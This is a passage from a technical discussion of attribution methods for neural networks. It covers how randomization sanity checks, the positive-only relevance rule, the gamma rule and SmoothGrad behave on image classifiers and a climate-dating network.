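A low randomization score doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test can penalise good explanations. For comparison, they blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On this measure, several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative values during the backward pass, also beat those three methods, although it does badly on the randomization test.

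One of the two main reasons given for the disagreement is that noise alone can pass the test. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their good scores.

The second reason is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so lower-layer neurons with large outputs are still likely to dominate the later layers. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a single neuron through random weights, and the outputs in one group are ten times as large as in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is about 3%, by the theorem in the paper. A faithful explanation should therefore keep some of its old pattern. This applies to the climate study, where Bommer and colleagues also scrambled the weights from the output layer down.

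Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that do respond. By that standard, the positive-only rule passes on the climate network, since a correlation of 0.42 is far from 1. Their reply doesn't address the cat and dog example, where the explanation failed to distinguish two classes even though no weights were scrambled. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.9 between decades in the climate maps is more worrying than the scrambling result.

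Researchers still use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and uses it as a complementary check, scrambling the last three layers of an image classifier. Sarpong and Commey list modified backward rules among the choices that commonly make a method fail such tests.

### A map that resembles its input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose another reason why these maps change so little. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, they argue that dropping negative terms pulls the explanation towards the input itself. They prove that in a wide network with one hidden layer and suitably random weights, the map is approximately a copy of the input. In their experiments with VGG-16, maps from the trained network resembled the photographs less closely than maps from an untrained one. The trained network's maps lost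 background such as leaves and branches but kept the outlines of the main object.

Zheng and colleagues dispute both earlier accounts. When they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of scrambling them, the maps changed a lot, and they present this as evidence against the convergence theory. But Sixt and colleagues had found that convergence is slower in convolutional layers, so such a drastic change could show up in the map even if the convergence theory is right. Zheng and colleagues also started the backward pass from either the strongest or the weakest 10% of active neurons. In the higher layers, both gave nearly the same map, so large outputs can't fully explain the insensitivity.

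For standardised temperatures, which can be negative, similar reasoning suggests that the positive-only map of a wide untrained network would show the size of each cell's departure from average. Such a map would look very robust. If the largest departure is about 4 standard deviations, test noise of 0.1 per cell moves the scaled map by a distance of about $11.7/4 = 2.9$. Two random maps differ by about 48, so the skill is $1 - 2.9/48$, or 0.94. The positive-only rule's 2023 score on Average Sensitivity also converts to 0.94.

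This means that a map made without the network could have had the same robustness score. The rule did more than copy the temperatures, though, because scrambling the network's weights changed its maps. A user can correlate each positive-only map with the absolute values of its input. If the correlation is high, the map mostly shows where the year was unusual and may reveal little about how the network dated it.

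### Why the advantage may vanish in a convolutional network

In the 2024 version, the rule lost its robustness advantage over most other contribution methods on the convolutional network. Its maps were also less concentrated, and its score for highlighting the North Atlantic fell from the highest on the fully connected network to the second lowest. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to the missing negative contributions but don't explain why these should matter more on the convolutional network. The network's structure suggests possible reasons, but nobody has tested them.

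A neuron in the first layer of the fully connected network divides its relevance among 13,680 cells. A convolutional neuron divides it among only the 36 cells in its window, even if all of them are close to average and the neuron is active only because of its bias. Suppose that only two cells in the window matter, and they contribute 0.02 and −0.01. The rule assigns all the relevance to the first cell because only its contribution is positive. With weights of 1, test noise of 0.1 could change the contributions to −0.08 and 0.09, which would move all the relevance to the second cell. In the fully connected network, the same two cells would receive almost no relevance in either case, because thousands of other contributions would be larger.

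Max pooling can cause similar jumps. If all the relevance in each block goes to the largest output, a slight change in the input can move that relevance to a different window.

Convolutional layers also mix relevance across the map less than fully connected layers do. Sixt and colleagues found that overlapping windows spread it more slowly, and that windows of a single cell don't spread it between locations at all. Different parts of the map can therefore respond separately to the layers above. This should make the explanation more specific to the decision, but it also removes some of the averaging that kept the explanation steady.

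Mixed rules are meant to combine the benefits of both approaches. A common one uses the plain rule in the final fully connected layers, where convergence is fastest, and a rule that gives more weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, scrambling the weights did change the maps, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker, while the fine detail stayed much the same. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, the mixed rule didn't solve the problem.

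The composite rule in the 2024 climate study had a similar trade-off. It was robust, but it was less faithful than most contribution methods and scored lowest for highlighting the North Atlantic.

Another compromise, the gamma rule, gives positive contributions extra weight but keeps the negative ones. It replaces each contribution $z$ with $z + \gamma z^+$ before computing the shares. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the plain rule, and as $\gamma$ grows the result approaches the positive-only rule. With $\gamma = 1$, the neuron's contributions become 6.0, −2.9 and 0.2, and its shares are 1.82, −0.88 and 0.06. An extra 0.01 of relevance then changes the map by about 0.028 in total, compared with 0.30 under the plain rule, and the map still shows the opposing evidence. The composite rule in the climate study includes a formula of this kind.

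Keeping more of the negative evidence makes the maps noisy again, though. Sixt and colleagues found that the variant with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ still converged. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were rather noisy.

### When to use it, and what to run beside it

The positive-only rule is reasonable for finding evidence that supports a decision when little evidence points the other way. Sixt and colleagues suggest brain scans of Alzheimer's patients as an example. The disease affects the whole brain, so local signs of damage can be enough to predict it, and the map has little conflicting evidence to leave out.

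The rule is less suited to dating a temperature map, especially for the middle decades, because a region can count against the 2030s by being either too warm or too cold. It is also a poor choice for explaining why the network preferred the 2030s to the 2040s, since its explanations for the two decades may be almost the same.

The plain rule is the best second method to run alongside the positive-only rule. It distributes the same score through the same network but keeps the negative contributions, so comparing the two maps shows what the positive-only rule left out. A simple measure of this is the total size of the negative values in the plain map divided by the total of the positive values. For the single neuron, the ratio is 2.9/3.1, or 94%, so the positive-only map omits nearly as much evidence as it shows. The omission would matter much less if the ratio were 5%.

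Bommer and colleagues chose the plain rule for their own fully connected network and suggested adding SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad responds more strongly to changes in the weights. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, so its map needn't agree with either contribution map. If a grid point was at its average temperature that year, the plain rule gives it zero, but SmoothGrad can still show that the network would respond to warming there.
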